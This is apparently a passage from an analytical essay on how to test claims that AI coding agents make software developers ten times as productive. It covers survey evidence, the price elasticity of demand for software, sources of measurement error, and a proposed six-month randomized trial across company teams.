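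Suppose encouragement raises the share of developers using an agent from 60% to 80%, and average output rises by 5% of what a developer produces without an agent. If the encouragement affected output only by persuading people to use the agent, those it persuaded must have gained about 25% on average (0.05 divided by 0.20). This estimate doesn't apply to the 60% who would have used an agent anyway, who may have gained more.

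Directly comparing work with and without AI requires paying people to give it up for a while. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of higher productivity. It suggests asking employers instead, and removing access for a month in some cases so that respondents have a reason to take the question seriously.

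A temporary, paid withdrawal of AI would test the tenfold claim better than a random rollout to teams, because it measures the whole gain at once. A random rollout is probably the best way to measure what the next tool adds.

### Cheaper software and demand

Suppose programmers really did become ten times as productive and software became ten times cheaper. People wouldn't necessarily want ten times as much of it. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity stays constant, a tenfold fall in price multiplies the quantity by 10 to the power of the elasticity:

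| Elasticity of demand | Quantity of software | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 16% of the old level |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% |
| 1 | 10 times | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 316% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold rise in productivity would increase the count of new software only about threefold. The Jevons paradox requires an elasticity above 1. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that cheaper programming makes software worthwhile for purposes that didn't justify the cost before, which would raise the elasticity, but it describes the effect on total demand as an open empirical question.

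When demand is weak, a count of new products also misses much of the benefit. Suppose people used to spend $100 on software, and the elasticity of demand is 0.5. The software they already bought now costs $10, which saves them $90. The additional software they buy is worth about $47 more to them than it costs. So about two thirds of the $137 gain comes from software they would have had anyway.

The same example shows how METR's three measures relate to demand, which *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) illustrates with a demand curve. The saving on the old quantity is $90. At the old price, the new quantity would cost $285 more than people now pay for it. The true gain is $137, which is much closer to $90 than to $285.

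If weak demand limits how much output grows, a tenfold productivity gain will still show up as a fall in hours worked. If output rises 3.2-fold while each hour of programming produces ten times as much, total programming hours must fall by 68%. Hours worked in the US computer systems design industry fell by only 0.2% in 2025, so there can't have been a tenfold gain across that industry that year, even with weak demand, unless programmers were spending most of their time on something other than programming.

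This example also assumes that software as a whole becomes ten times cheaper. If coding is 30% of the cost and only coding becomes ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 27%. With an elasticity of 0.5, people would buy only 17% more software. So a modest rise in output is compatible with a tenfold gain in coding, but not with a tenfold gain in everything programmers do.

### Other sources of error

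Weak demand is one of several reasons a study could miss a real gain. Other factors can make a gain appear where there is none.

| Source of error | Effect on the apparent gain | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People build private tools | Too low | Ask companies and developers what they built and still use |
| Software takes time to reach users | Too low | Follow the same projects for at least a year |
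| Companies cut staff instead of producing more | Too low | Divide output by hours worked |
| Quality improves | Too low | Measure faults, speed and what users would pay |
| The comparison group secretly uses AI | Too low | Check tool logs |
| Spam and bulk uploads | Too high | Count only software that people still use months later |
| New makers | Too high | Follow people who were already making software |
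| More funding | Too high | Divide output by all hours, including contractors' |
| Longer code or smaller tasks | Too high | Define the tasks before anyone starts |

Secret AI use in the comparison group can greatly shrink the measured effect. If AI made everyone who used it ten times as fast, and half of the comparison group secretly used it, the typical difference between the groups would be only about 3.2-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale.

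Several errors can also occur together and partly cancel out. Suppose the number of new apps triples. If newcomers made a third of the new total, established makers released twice as many as before. If funding let those makers work 25% more hours, they released 1.6 times as many apps per hour. If each app was also 25% more valuable, they produced twice as much value per hour.

### A proposed study

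The following trial could test the tenfold claim in about six months.

**Participants.** Fifteen companies of different sizes would each provide four software teams of about six people. Each team would include the people who decide what to build and who write, test and release the code, so that the result reflects a bottleneck at any stage. Some teams would maintain old products and others would build new ones, because METR's first trial covered only mature projects.

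**Assignment.** All 60 teams get four weeks of training with the best available coding agents. Researchers then randomly pick one of the four teams at each company to work without generative AI for 12 weeks. The other three can use any AI tools they like, and researchers check logs to see whether the teams follow the rules. Each team has a one-in-four chance of losing AI, which should deter fewer people from taking part than METR's trials did, where AI was forbidden for half of the tasks.

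*Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) points out that experiments on teams are extremely expensive and that the companies willing to run them tend to be large. To attract smaller companies, the sponsor could pay the salaries of the teams working without AI. Paying 90 people $4,000 a week each for 12 weeks would cost about $4.3 million.

Before the draw, each team's managers list the features and repairs they want, with a written standard for accepting each one and a score for its value. Outside engineers estimate how long each item would take without AI. The list should contain about 120 weeks' work at the team's old pace, since a team that became ten times as productive could finish that much in 12 weeks.

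The main outcome is the total value of accepted items per hour worked. An item counts only if users have it by the end of the 12 weeks and it still works eight weeks later. Reviewers who don't know which teams had AI decide whether each item meets its standard. Teams may also do work that isn't on the list, because AI may be most useful for work that nobody would otherwise have planned. The reviewers score this work separately.

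The researchers also record code, pull requests, releases, faults, time use and spending on AI. They check revenue after a year, but 15 teams without AI are too few for a precise estimate.

**Possible results.** Suppose that, after adjusting for each team's earlier output, the logarithm of value per hour has a standard deviation of 0.5 across teams. The 95% confidence interval would then extend from the estimate divided by 1.34 to the estimate multiplied by 1.34. The researchers should publish their interpretation of each result before the trial starts:

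| Estimated multiplier | Confidence interval | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7.5 to 13.4 | Supports a tenfold gain |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.7 | Supports a gain of about twofold and rules out tenfold |
| 1 | 0.75 to 1.34 | No sign of a gain, and rules out one of 1.5 or more |

An estimate of 4 would mean that AI more than doubles a team's productivity but falls well short of the tenfold claim. If the teams with AI wrote ten times as much code but delivered only twice as much value, the claim would hold for code but not for finished work. The result could also differ between old and new products. With half as many teams of each kind, the interval would widen to a factor of about 1.5 in each direction, still narrow enough to distinguish a doubling from a tenfold gain.

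Some companies would still refuse to take part. If a third of those invited refused and had tenfold gains, while the rest had twofold gains, the whole group would produce about 4.7 times as much as without AI, assuming the companies were otherwise alike. The researchers should ask companies that refuse to share their records from before and after they adopted AI, and compare their change in output with that of the trial teams that kept using AI.
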